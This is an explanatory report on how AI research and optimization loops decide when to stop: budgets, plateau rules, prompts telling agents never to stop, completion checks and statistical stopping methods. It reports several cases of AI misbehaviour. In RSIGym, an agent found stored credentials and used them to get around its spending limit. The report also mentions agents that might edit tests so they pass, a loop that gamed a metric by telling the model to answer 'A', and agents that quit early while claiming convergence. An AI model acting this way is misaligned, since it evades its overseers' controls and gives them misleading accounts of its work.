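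The researchers let the runs from scratch continue to 20 iterations even after the stopping rule applied. Stopping when it applied would have produced solutions that beat 65.76% of human teams on average, compared with 67.25% after all 20 iterations. The extra search improved the final ranking in 6 contests, worsened it in 5 and made no difference in the other 5. It could worsen a ranking because the system chose solutions by their scores on its own validation data, and higher scores there did not always carry over to Kaggle's test data. For this version, the rule would have avoided most of the computation and made the average ranking only slightly worse. Tan and colleagues did not run the same comparison for the full system.

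### An aerospace agent with seven stopping conditions

The aerospace agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* has the most complete set of limits among these systems. It adjusts the settings used to train small neural networks that steer spacecraft. A controlling program, separate from the language model, ends the campaign as soon as any of these conditions holds:

- the elapsed time exceeds its limit
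- the number of successful experiments reaches its cap
- the best result reaches the target
- the number of iterations reaches its cap
- three proposals in a row fail or are invalid
- spending on the language model exceeds its cap
- the results have reached a plateau

The plateau rule allows for noise. Training the same network twice can give different results, because the process includes random choices. To measure this variation, the system trains the starting configuration several times and calculates the standard deviation σ of the results. If lower scores are better, the campaign has reached a plateau when

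*b* − *f* < σ for each of the last six successful experiments

where *f* is the result of an experiment and *b* is the best result from before those six. In AgentGA a tiny gain is enough to keep the search going, but here an improvement counts only if it is at least as large as the noise.

This rule can be too strict late in a campaign. In one of the two test problems, the task was to dock with another spacecraft while staying out of a forbidden zone around it. The score was the average distance from the docking point plus a penalty for time spent in the zone. The starting configuration scored 8.45 with a standard deviation (σ) of 1.55, and the target was 0.7. With that σ, a drop from 1.5 to 0.8 would not count as an improvement. The score cannot fall below 0, so once the best result is under 1.55, no later result can improve on it by more than σ. The rule would then end the campaign within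 six more successful experiments unless one of them reached the target first.

Good configurations were far less noisy than the starting one. The final configuration averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a threshold based on the noise near the current best would suit the end of the search better. For problems without a noise measurement, the system sets the threshold at 5% of the current best score. This threshold shrinks as the score falls, which keeps it from being too large late in the search.

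The language-model agent can also ask to stop, but it has to justify the request. The controlling program accepts if the agent has reached the target. Otherwise, the agent must have completed at least six experiments and tried changes in at least four areas, such as the training data, the network's architecture and the length of training. If the agent reports success without having reached the target, the program rejects the request.

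In the reported campaigns, the researchers removed the target and the baseline from the problem description so that the agent had to search for a good configuration instead of working backwards from a known answer. Only the controlling program could check whether a result was good enough. The agent ran 57 experiments on one problem and 23 on the docking problem, where its best single result was 0.33. The paper does not report which condition ended either campaign.

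### Optional stopping rules in open-source tools

GEPA, an open-source tool that evolves prompts, code and other text, offers a similar range of stopping conditions but lets the user choose among them. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists "stoppers" for the number of evaluator calls, elapsed time, a target score and a period without improvement. Others end the run when the user interrupts it from the keyboard or when a particular file appears. All of them are off by default, and GEPA's *EngineConfig* has no preset limit on evaluator calls or proposed candidates.

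According to the source code on GEPA's *optimize* page, GEPA will not start a run without at least one stopping condition. However, naming a folder for the results is enough to meet this requirement, because GEPA then automatically adds a stopper that looks for a file called `gepa.stop` in that folder. A user who names a folder and sets no other stopping condition therefore gets a run with no budget, which continues until someone creates the file or an error interrupts it.

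GEPA also has a setting for the perfect score, which is 1 by default. When a candidate reaches that score on the small batch of examples GEPA is using to look for improvements, GEPA skips that update to save effort. The run then continues with other batches and candidates.

By default, a run with several stoppers ends when any one of them applies, but users can instead require all of them to apply. GEPA's *Stop conditions* gives an example that combines 200 evaluator calls with a score of 0.95. If both must apply, the 200 calls are a minimum, and the run never ends unless a candidate reaches 0.95. The same guide advises users to always set a maximum budget "to prevent runaway optimization."

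Some packages built around GEPA simplify the decision. DSPy, a framework for building programs that use language models, requires exactly one of three budget settings: a number of evaluator calls, a number of passes through the data, or a light, medium or heavy preset. DSPy's *GEPA in depth* describes these as different units for the same budget. Another package, gepa-adk, treats patience and the number of iterations as basic settings. Its *Stop Callbacks* presents score targets and time limits as extras for more advanced use.

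ShinkaEvolve, an evolutionary system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, runs for 50 generations by default. Sakana AI's *Core Runtime API* lists no target or patience setting for the search. The user can set a spending cap, which is off by default. The system stops requesting new candidates when it reaches this cap, according to Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve*.

Two of ShinkaEvolve's settings resemble stopping rules, but neither ends a run. The first starts a new island after 100 generations without improvement. It is off by default, and even if turned on, it could not take effect within the default limit of 50 generations. The second, called early stopping, uses a target score to cut short the repeated tests of a single candidate. For example, an evaluator set to run each program ten times might stop after four if the program is unlikely to beat the target. The search then moves on to the next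 candidate.

In OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, the user sets the number of iterations. The suggested starting point, to save money, is 100 to 200 iterations. At the prices listed in OpenEvolve's documentation, that would cost $1 to $10 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $15 to $120 with OpenAI's o3, both older models. The code includes a sample configuration for early stopping, separate from the default, so users apparently have to choose to have a run stop when progress plateaus.

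Default budgets also affect published comparisons. Tan and colleagues compared AgentGA with other systems, including AIDE, which searches over versions of a machine-learning program. They gave AgentGA and AIDE the same language model but left AIDE at its default budget, so it used far less computing power. AgentGA beat 71.13% of human teams on average and AIDE beat 57.61%. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison doesn't show how AIDE would have done with as much computing power as AgentGA.

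### Budgets that the agent can see

In most of these systems, a program outside the language model tracks the budget. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the budget part of the agent's task. Its agents improve a smaller language model by changing its training data, its training settings and the code that lets it use tools. In the main experiments, an agent could spend $500 on services such as training and testing for each of five benchmarks. Every service reports its cost, and the agent can check its balance at any time. When the money runs out, the platform refuses further paid work and stops any training in progress.

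An agent therefore has to decide how to divide its money between generating data, training models and testing them, and it can submit its result early. The six agents spent from 6.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol) to 83.3% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5) of their combined $2,500. GPT-6 Sol also had the lowest overall result, and on two benchmarks it submitted a system without completing a single test of it. But spending more did not reliably lead to better results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent $1,096 and did better overall than GPT-6 Astra, which spent $1,343.

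Meng and colleagues also doubled the budget to $1,000 for two agents on two benchmarks. Three of the four results improved, two of them only slightly. In the fourth, Claude Opus 5 spent about twice as much and got a worse result. No agent used up the larger budget. Each combination had only one run, so chance may explain some of these differences.

Tan and colleagues saw agents stop early in a simpler setting. They told a single agent to make 180 attempts at each Kaggle contest, the nominal number for a full AgentGA run, but the software did not enforce this number. In 14 of the 16 contests, the agent stopped before using 90% of the attempts, after a median of 22.5 scored experiments. Many of the agents noted the unused attempts and explained that their results had converged or that further differences were noise. But in 11 of those 14 contests, the agent's best score came in the last fifth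 of its experiments, so it was still making progress when it stopped. AgentGA reached a better validation score than the single agent in 11 of the 14 contests.

When the agent can end the run, a budget set by people is only an upper limit. If the agent stops too soon, a larger budget will not help. To prevent this, autoresearch includes an instruction to the agent not to stop.

A budget also limits only the spending it measures. In RSIGym, the researchers paid for the agents' own use of language models through a separate account, and its login details were stored where the agents could read them. In one run, Claude Opus 5 found these details and used them to send requests to about 14 models. It checked its balance before and after and saw that the requests cost it nothing. An AI system monitoring the run reported this, and the researchers stopped the run and excluded it from the results.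 The agent's 15 successful requests were worth only about $0.06, but the same method would have let it get around its spending limit on a much larger scale.

### Comparing the systems

The table covers the systems whose stopping rules are documented in most detail.

| System | Score | Budget | Target | Plateau rule | Default setting | Who or what can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud | One or more numbers from the user's evaluator | Candidates, time | None | None; advice to pause and revise after about 1,550 candidates | 100 candidates, 24 hours | The service; the user can pause it |
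| AgentGA | Average result on validation data | Iterations | None | 3 iterations without improvement | 20 iterations and the plateau rule, as used in the experiments | The controlling program |
| Aerospace agent | One number per problem, such as docking error | Time, experiments, iterations, failures, money | Yes | 6 experiments with no gain larger than the noise | All conditions are part of the loop | The controlling program; the agent, if it can justify stopping |
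| GEPA | The user's metric | Evaluator calls, candidates, time | Optional | Optional | None; the user must choose a condition | The program; the user, through a file or the keyboard |
| ShinkaEvolve | A combined score from the user's evaluator | Generations, money | None for the search | None that ends the search | 50 generations, no spending cap | The program |
| RSIGym | Average result on a benchmark | Money | None | None | $500 per benchmark in the main experiments | The agent; the platform, when the money runs out |

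The preference for budgets also appears in systems that aren't built on language models. Gradient-Free-Optimizers' *Stopping Conditions* describes a numerical optimization library that runs for a fixed number of iterations by default, with a time limit, a target score and a plateau rule as options.

This arrangement is practical because a developer can choose a default of 100 candidates without knowing anything about the user's problem. No default target would suit every problem, since a score of 0.95 could be excellent for one and impossible for another. The right patience setting also depends on the problem, as AgentGA's results show, although researchers have developed statistical methods that use a run's own results to estimate whether more search is worthwhile. The aerospace researchers could build in a target because they defined each problem in advance and had a conventional solver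 that showed how well a spacecraft could perform. Users of a general tool have to supply that knowledge themselves, and most of these tools will run without it.

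## Telling an agent to keep going or to finish

In some research systems, the stopping rule is a sentence in the prompt, and it works only if the agent follows it. No program counts candidates or compares the score with a target. The best-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026 with an instruction to the agent never to stop.

### How autoresearch works

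In autoresearch, a coding agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, lists three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` prepares the training data and contains the evaluator. The agent may not change it.
- `train.py` contains the model and the code that trains it. This is the only file the agent edits, but it can change anything in it.
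- `program.md` contains the instructions to the agent, in ordinary English. The user writes and revises this file.

The only score is validation bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it has not trained on. A model that predicts better needs fewer bits to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. Counting per byte allows a fair comparison between models that divide text into chunks (tokens) of different lengths. For example, a model that needs 4.8 bits for each 5-byte token looks worse per token than one that needs 4 bits for each 4-byte token, but it needs fewer bits per byte (0.96 compared with 1.0).

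In each experiment, the agent edits `train.py`, records the change with the version-control tool git, trains the model for exactly five minutes and reads the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next experiment. Otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night.

Karpathy also asks the agent to consider simplicity, according to the coding-tool company Verdent. The agent should reject a tiny gain that makes the code ugly, and always keep a change that deletes code without losing performance. It therefore has to judge whether each change is worth keeping, but never whether the model as a whole is good enough.

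The fixed training time makes experiments comparable, whatever the agent changes. It also favours models that learn quickly on the machine at hand, so Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable. For example, the agent kept a change that halved the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment) so that more adjustments fit into five minutes.

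A passage in `program.md` begins with the words NEVER STOP. As Verdent quotes the passage, the agent must not pause to ask whether it should continue or has reached a good stopping point, because the user might be asleep. In his post announcing the project, Karpathy gave the goal as "the fastest research progress indefinitely and without any of your own involvement."

The investor Garry Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reproduces that post along with Karpathy's chart of an early run, in which the agent kept 15 changes from 83 experiments. A larger run on eight processors had reached 276 experiments and 29 kept changes when Karpathy wrote that he would leave it running for a while. In one overnight run, 126 experiments lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, according to VentureBeat. (Whether gains this small are more than noise is a separate question.)

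The most widely reported run lasted two days. VentureBeat and Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, both report about 700 experiments and about 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all of these improvements to a larger model, and the time it needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. None of these accounts explains why a run ended at 83, 126 or 700 experiments.

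### A limit on each experiment but not on the run

In Kahn's *Fortune* article, the analyst Janakiram MSV interpreted the instructions differently. He recommended `program.md` as a model for instructing any AI agent, partly because he thought it contained stopping criteria. In Kahn's summary, these criteria set how long each loop lasts and when the agent should end the run and report back.

The first half of this is right, since each training run ends after five minutes. The second half does not fit the text Verdent quotes, which forbids the agent from even asking whether to stop. The five-minute limit controls the cost of each experiment, but the total cost also depends on how many experiments run before a person intervenes. A user who forgot about the agent for a week would return to about 2,000 experiments, unless a crash or a spending limit set elsewhere had ended the run first.

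### Other versions of the instruction

Researchers who adapted autoresearch often kept the instruction but changed what ends the run. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which uses the loop to develop prediction models that are easy to interpret, stays closest to the original. Its instruction is "Run until manually stopped." If the agent stops anyway, a program replies "Continue." The user ends the run after deciding that there have been enough iterations, typically between 50 and 200.

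*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies the method to medical AI, reuses much of Karpathy's wording but sets a number of loops that the agent must complete before stopping. After the last loop, the agent follows a separate file of instructions for testing the final model and writes a completion file that another program is waiting for.

*Agentic Design of Compositional Descriptors via Autoresearch for Materials Science Applications* (2026) describes a system in which the user tells an agent to continue until a status script returns the word STOP. The agent designs numerical descriptions of a material's composition, which a fixed model uses to predict the material's properties. According to the paper, the script spares the agent from tracking complicated stopping conditions. Users can also add their own conditions.

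The instructions for EnvOpt describe finishing in more detail. EnvOpt reorganizes the data and tools an AI assistant works with so that the assistant can do its tasks at lower cost. A research agent changes this environment, runs the assistant on training tasks, keeps what helps and tries again. In *ENVOPT*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tell the agent not to stop early and to treat its first improvement "as the start, not the end." But the agent may finish when it has run out of ideas or spent its budget, which is $30 for one set of office tasks. It then writes a short report, which the prompt describes as the finish line.

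The same prompt calls the $30 "a ceiling, not a target" and asks the agent not to spend money for the sake of it. An agent that follows all these instructions has to decide for itself when its ideas have run out.

For a second set of tasks, the budget is $100 and the prompt requires the agent to cut the assistant's costs by at least 20%. The prompt includes a story, apparently meant to motivate the agent, in which the project will lose its funding and the team will be gone if the agent falls short. Reaching 20% does not end the session, and the agent is supposed to keep going beyond that minimum. The finished environment cut costs by 47.65% on tasks the agent had never seen.

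In this second version, a program ends the session as soon as the report file appears, so Li and colleagues warn the agent not to create the file early as a draft. Each session is one step in a longer run. After each step, another program tests the new environment on separate validation tasks. If the assistant's costs have risen, or its success rate has fallen by more than a set tolerance, the run ends and the system returns the previous environment. On the first set of tasks, the run ended at the fifth step, when the results began to level off.

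### Why agents stop early

Designers write these instructions because agents often stop long before they have to. A coding agent works in turns. It can edit files and run programs for hours during a turn, but once it writes a closing message, the software waits for the user to reply. If the run is unattended, the processor can sit idle until morning.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent up to 10 hours on one graphics processor to train a small language model to score as high as possible on a particular benchmark. Many agents stopped well before the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped within two to three hours. GPT-5.3 Codex stopped after an average of 53 minutes at the medium reasoning setting and 99 minutes at the high setting. The researchers also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before 10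 hours.

The prompt may be part of the reason. Rank and colleagues set a maximum time and told the agents never to ask for feedback, but did not ask them to use all of it. They wrote that they would evaluate the results "once you are done," which left the agents to decide when to stop.

It is hard to know how much agents would have gained by using the remaining time. Among agents that ran in the same software, those that worked longer tended to score higher, and Rank and colleagues suggest that encouraging agents to use all their time could improve results. But this could be because agents with better ideas both work longer and score higher. The paper's tests with different time limits are more informative. GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to 10 hours, while Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off after about 5, so an instruction to keep going would probably have helped the first agent more.

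In Tan and colleagues' test of a single agent on Kaggle contests, most runs in which the agent quit early had produced their best result near the end. This also suggests that quitting early lost some progress.

Some agents stop before running any experiments. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which tests agents on 100 research tasks, describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max stopped after about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and how to disprove it, followed by a message that it was ready for the next instruction. The run scored zero.

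Some agents also stop early because they misunderstand the software. An agent may start a long job in the background and end its turn to wait for the result, but ending the turn also ends the session. Rank and colleagues added a warning about this for agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Li and colleagues give a similar warning in their instructions, because nothing would wake the agent when the job finished.

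### Restarting the agent from outside

A prompt is not always enough to keep an agent working, so many developers also use a program that restarts it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that runs for tens of hours. Whenever the agent ends its turn, a program replies, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." A research skill (a set of reusable instructions for agents) on skills.cat requires a continuity loop, with the warning that the research otherwise stops after one cycle.

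The chip company Cerebras had to build such a loop to use autoresearch with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the command it used runs Codex once and then exits. In Cerebras' *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), a short script starts Codex, lets it do one experiment and starts it again. Each new session reads the earlier results from a file. The script also let Cerebras set a budget of six hours for each of the two models it was comparing.

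Restarting an agent keeps it busy, but the work may not be useful. In *Is this machine playing?*, the agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Starting a fresh session every hour helped. Five minutes before each restart, the program prompted the agent to update its notes for the next session.

Cerebras had a different problem when it left agents running overnight on a second project. The goal was to run a large language model in 20% of its usual memory. By morning, the agent had switched to testing how little of the model it needed to keep at least 95% accuracy. The answer was somewhat useful, but the tests did not save any memory, and the leftover files led later experiments further off track. After 12 hours, Cerebras cleared out the distracting files, gave each experiment its own folder, checked the results more often and steered the agent back to the task.

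The simplest kind of restart feeds an agent the same prompt forever. Garry Tan describes a one-line program by the developer Geoffrey Huntley that does this with a coding agent. Anthropic later released its own version for Claude Code, with conditions for completion and limits on the number of iterations.

### Giving the agent a condition for being finished

Claude Code now has a command, `/goal`, that lets the user describe the end of a task. The user types a condition, such as that all the tests in a certain folder pass, and the agent starts working towards it. According to Anthropic, each time the agent ends a turn, the software normally sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model. That model returns one of three verdicts:

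- **Not yet met:** the agent starts another turn, with the smaller model's reason as guidance.
- **Met:** the goal is complete and the loop ends.
- **Impossible:** the loop ends because nothing the agent does could meet the condition.

Without this command, the agent stops when it judges that its work is done. The second model adds a separate judgment, but it cannot run programs or open files, so it relies on the agent to run the tests and show the results in the conversation. Anthropic therefore recommends a measurable end state and a stated way to prove it, such as a test command that finishes without errors. The user should also list anything that must not change. Otherwise the agent might, for example, edit the tests to make them pass.

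A user can add a budget to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns." The smaller model checks this limit from the conversation too, so the limit is less dependable than a counter in the software. However the goal is worded, the software stops the loop and returns control to the user if the agent replies several times in a row without using any tools.

Codex has a similar goal mode. The blog gu-log (2026) explains why a request such as "make the code better" works in a conversation but not as a goal. The agent may make a few changes, find no way to prove that the code is better, and decide too early that it has finished. Or it may keep changing things indefinitely because the goal doesn't define when the code is good enough.

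For longer projects, the user can divide the work into milestones and have the agent check each one. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a project in which Codex ran tests and other automatic checks after its milestones and fixed any failures before continuing.

Autoresearch could use a completion condition as well. A user could ask for a score of 0.98 bits per byte or lower, with a limit of 100 experiments. Under that condition, the agent would have stopped partway through the overnight run that went from 0.9979 to 0.9697. "The lowest possible score" would not work as a condition, because no experiment could show that the agent had met it. Choosing the target score is the difficult part. Someone who needs a model of a certain quality can base the target on that need, but Karpathy wants the fastest possible progress, which gives him no reason to stop at 0.98 instead of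 0.97.

Some research problems are finished once they have a correct solution, because there is no score left to raise. Garry Tan reports, for example, that Claude Opus 4.6 took an hour and 31 explorations to solve a graph theory problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for weeks. Formal proofs are a clearer case, because a proof checker (a program that verifies every step) either accepts or rejects them.

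### Loops that never end by mistake

Agents can also keep running when nobody wants them to. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 6,549 open-source projects that use language-model agents for loops that could repeat expensive steps without an effective limit. Their scanner reported 74 such loops, and they confirmed 68 by reading the code. These were in 47 projects, less than 1% of those searched. The scanner missed at least 7 other loops, which the researchers confirmed after checking what two other methods had found. They examined the code without running it, so the loops could run forever but have not necessarily done so.

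The most common fault, found in 17 cases, was retrying without a limit. In the LiteRAG project, the program asks a language model for a plan until it gets a usable one. If the model keeps returning plans in the wrong format, the program keeps making paid requests. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and trying again. Each attempt makes the conversation longer, so the next one costs more. In 26 of the 68 cases, ending the loop depended on the model's output.

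Popular tools for building agents already offer limits on turns or iterations, but a limit has to cover the loop that repeats. Hou and colleagues give the example of a cap on the turns an agent can take each time a program calls it. The cap ends each call, but the program can keep calling the agent forever. Autoresearch similarly limits each training run but deliberately sets no limit on the loop around those runs.

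Hou and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the model to stop by itself. They recommend limiting the number of turns and retries, the time these take, and the length of the stored conversation. Their scanner would not catch the endless loop in autoresearch, because it looks for loops in a project's source code and Karpathy wrote this one in English in `program.md`.

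## Working out when further search stops paying

A budget or a patience setting ends a run regardless of whether the next candidate is likely to add enough to justify the resources it would use. Once those resources count against the result, even a maximizer has a reason to stop. By the 1970s economists had worked out exactly when to stop a simple kind of search, and researchers have since adapted the idea to tuning machine-learning models. A method from October 2026 instead tests whether a language-model loop is still making worthwhile progress.

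### A stopping point that depends on cost

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) describes a decision maker called Pandora who faces several closed boxes. Each box contains a reward of unknown size, and she has to pay to open it. She can stop at any time, and she keeps only the best reward she has found. In a research loop, opening a box corresponds to generating and scoring a candidate.

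Suppose every box costs *c* to open and the rewards are independent draws from the same known distribution. If Pandora's best reward so far is *y*, another box helps only if its reward *X* is higher, so its expected gain is E[max(*X* − *y*, 0)]. This gain shrinks as *y* rises. At some value *z* it equals the cost:

*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)]

Weitzman calls *z* the reservation price. Opening another box is worth the cost only while Pandora's best reward so far is below *z*, so she should stop as soon as it reaches *z*. She doesn't need to plan beyond the next box, because her best reward can never fall, and so if another box isn't worth opening now, it won't be worth opening later.

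If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the next one exceeds *z* with probability 1 − *z*, and when it does, it exceeds it by (1 − *z*)/2 on average. The equation becomes

*c* = (1 − *z*)² / 2, so *z* = 1 − √(2*c*)

A cost of 0.02 per box gives a reservation price of 0.8. Pandora then opens five boxes on average, pays 0.10 and ends with an average reward of 0.90, which leaves 0.80 after costs. A cost of 0.005 gives a reservation price of 0.9. She then opens ten boxes on average, pays 0.05 and ends with an average reward of 0.95, which leaves 0.90. In both cases the average reward after costs equals the reservation price, *z*, because *z* is also the expected value of the whole search when the supply of boxes is unlimited. Cutting the cost per box to a quarter doubles the average number of boxes she opens. If opening boxes is free, *z* is 1, and she has no reason to stop at any reward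 below 1.

Pandora behaves like Simon's house seller, except that she calculates her price. This requires knowing the distribution of rewards and the search cost in the same units as the score.

In Weitzman's main result, the boxes differ, each has its own reservation price, and Pandora should open the one with the highest price first. In his example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker to develop. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 after costs and interest, compared with 19.7 for omega. Yet the department should start with omega, because a success would end the search and alpha would still be available after a failure. The full plan is worth 56.3 if the department starts with omega and 55.9 if it starts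 with alpha. By the same reasoning, a loop that can choose between a safe edit and a risky rewrite may do better to try the rewrite first.

The rule depends on the boxes being independent. In most research loops, each candidate is a modified version of an earlier one, so one good result changes the prospects of later candidates. Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated if opening one box gave information about others.

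Repeated sampling from a language model is a closer match, because each answer to the same prompt is a fresh draw, but nobody knows the distribution. In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) estimate the reservation price from the answers so far. They deliberately err high so that the method keeps sampling while it has little data. Their method matched the quality of generating a fixed number of answers while generating 15% to 35% fewer. *BEACON* (2025) starts from the same search problem and updates its estimate of the distribution after every answer.

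### Stopping rules for tuning models

Bayesian optimization chooses which expensive experiment to run next. People often use it to tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training a model. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far, then predicts how well each untried setting will do and how uncertain that prediction is. These predictions can replace the known distribution in Weitzman's rule, and each new result updates them.

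In *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2025) stop the search when no untried setting has an expected improvement greater than its cost. The user has to supply an exchange rate between cost and score. For example, someone willing to use 1,000 seconds of computing to raise accuracy by 0.01 would set the rate at 0.00001 accuracy per second.

Most earlier stopping rules ignore cost. Besides simple patience, Xie and colleagues list rules that stop when recent gains are small compared with the spread of earlier results, or when the predicted improvement falls below a preset threshold. Other rules estimate how far the best result could still be from the optimum and stop when that gap is small. These tend to run for a long time because they keep searching even when closing the remaining gap would cost more than it is worth.

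In tests on hyperparameter and network-design problems, the cost-aware rule stopped before the cap of 200 trials in 584 of 600 runs. Xie and colleagues also compared it with six other rules on 35 tuning tasks, counting both the quality of the result and the cost of reaching it. It ranked in the top three on 21 to 28 of the tasks, depending on the price of computing and the search method. Plain patience and another simple heuristic did better on two of the three network-design datasets. The rule can stop too soon while the statistical model is still unreliable, so the researchers do not let it end a run during the first 20 trials.

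Looking only one step ahead causes another problem when steps build on each other. Vu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization*, study searches that can pause training one model, work on another and return to the first later. Suppose each further stretch of training carries a penalty equivalent to 0.002 in score, and the expected gain is 0.001 from the next stretch and 0.010 from the one after it. A one-step rule stops, although the two stretches together have an expected gain of 0.011 for a penalty of 0.004. Vu and colleagues therefore check two steps ahead before accepting a stop. This improved the outcome on two of three benchmarks when the penalty for training was low, but the one-step rule was usually about as good when the penalty was high.

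A language-model loop probably faces a worse version of the same problem, because a rewrite may lower the score until several later edits repair it. It also lacks the statistical model. Hyperparameters are a list of numbers, so a program can predict the result of an untried combination from the results of similar ones. Predicting the score of a program that the language model has not yet written is much harder.

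### Testing whether new versions still help

In *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?*, Yin, Liu and Qi (2026) use only the results that a loop already produces, instead of making such predictions. Their method suits systems that repeatedly edit a prompt or a set of instructions for a language model. In each round, the system tests a new version on a fixed set of validation tasks and keeps it if it gets more answers right than the current version.

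The method compares the two versions task by task. The outcome *X* is +1 if the new version corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it makes a right answer wrong, and 0 otherwise. The method includes rejected proposals in this comparison. The best score would be a poor substitute because it doesn't change after a rejected proposal, whether that proposal narrowly missed or ruined half the answers.

The user chooses ε, the smallest average gain that would justify another round. With ε = 0.01 and 200 tasks, a proposal has to add two correct answers on average. The method then gathers evidence that the proposals are falling short of this. The evidence starts at 1, and each task multiplies it by

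1 + λ(ε − *X*)

where λ is a number between 0 and 0.5 called the betting fraction. The name comes from a way of testing hypotheses in which a gambler bets, task after task, that the average gain has dropped below ε. While the proposals are still worth at least ε, the gambler cannot expect to make money. A gambler who has multiplied the original stake by 20 has therefore found good evidence that worthwhile progress is over. With λ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the factors are:

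| Effect of the new version on a task | *X* | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a wrong answer | +1 | 0.604 |
| Changes nothing | 0 | 1.004 |
| Spoils a right answer | −1 | 1.404 |

Suppose each proposal ties with the current version on all 200 tasks. Each round then multiplies the evidence by 1.004²⁰⁰, or about 2.22. The evidence reaches 2.2 after the first round, 4.9 after the second, 11.0 after the third and 24.4 after the fourth, when it first passes 20. If each proposal instead corrected two answers and spoiled none, each round would shrink the evidence by a factor of about 0.80.

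Evidence builds up more slowly when proposals change many answers in both directions. A version that corrects ten answers and spoils ten others is no better overall, yet with λ = 0.4 it cuts the evidence to 0.39 of its previous value. Yin and colleagues' main experiments use a betting fraction that adapts to earlier rounds and shrinks when outcomes vary a lot. With λ = 0.1, the same proposal multiplies the evidence by about 1.10, so reaching 20 would take about 30 such rounds.

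Useful early rounds could push the evidence so low that it would take a long time to recover after progress ended. The method therefore starts a new product in every round, continues updating the earlier ones, and tracks the largest. It raises an alarm and stops the loop when the largest product reaches 1/δ, where δ is a setting that controls false alarms. With the default δ of 0.05, the threshold is 20.

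If the proposals stay worthwhile throughout, the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ rounds. At the default δ, this is only 20 rounds, a weak guarantee for a run of 40. Setting δ = 0.01 raises the guarantee to 100 rounds and delays stopping only slightly in the reported tests. The loop still stops at round 4 on the SearchQA benchmark, and it stops at round 5 instead of 4 on GSM8K.

Evidence takes several rounds to build up, so the alarm comes some time after progress has ended. The method therefore returns an earlier version. It finds the product that is largest at the alarm, treats the round in which that product started as the point where worthwhile progress ended, and returns the version from just before that round.

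### What the early stops saved and cost

Yin and colleagues ran each loop to the end of its budget so they could compare the version their method would have returned with the one the full run selected. They tested both versions on the same questions, which the loop had never used. The main experiments used SkillOpt, a system that edits a document of instructions, with the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

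| Benchmark | Stopped at | Tokens saved | Accuracy at the start | Early stop | Full run | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | Round 4 of 40 | 91.6% | 77.21% | 82.43% | 82.00% | −1.10 to +1.96 |
| GSM8K | Round 4 of 40 | 89.8% | 84.00% | 97.40% | 98.20% | −1.91 to +0.31 |
| OfficeQA | Round 8 of 16 | 48.4% | 14.53% | 32.56% | 33.72% | −8.72 to +6.39 |

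On SearchQA, the method returned the version from round 1, and the remaining 39 rounds of the full run produced nothing clearly better. Three rounds of ties could not have triggered the alarm there, even with the largest betting fraction, so some later proposals must have made previously correct answers wrong.

Stopping early seems to lower GSM8K scores by about a point. The interval around the first loss includes zero, but Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other language models, and the early stop scored lower both times, by 1.6 and 1.2 points. A user might accept that loss in return for 85% to 93% fewer tokens. The OfficeQA interval is too wide to show whether stopping early raises or lowers the score, since it runs from a loss of almost nine points to a gain of six.

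OfficeQA also had only 24 validation tasks. With so few, a run of ties would take at least 26 rounds to trigger the alarm, and the budget was only 16. The alarm went off at round 8 only because some proposals made the results worse. When the validation set is small, the lack of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the search is still making progress.

The method correctly raised no alarm on SpreadsheetBench, where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70% over 16 rounds, with gains as late as round 11.

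On LiveMath, a set of mathematics questions, SkillOpt found a real improvement early and then made little progress for many rounds. In round 16 it accepted instructions that told the model to answer "A" without reasoning. Accuracy jumped because the correct answers were unevenly distributed among the options. The stopping method had raised its alarm in round 8, before this metric gaming, and would have returned the version from round 1.

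The method cannot recognize gaming, as Yin and colleagues point out. It stopped because the gains had run out. If SkillOpt had found the trick in round 3, the method would have counted the jump in accuracy as evidence of progress. It would have missed the discovery in round 16 even if that had been a real breakthrough.

### Whether a plateau lasts

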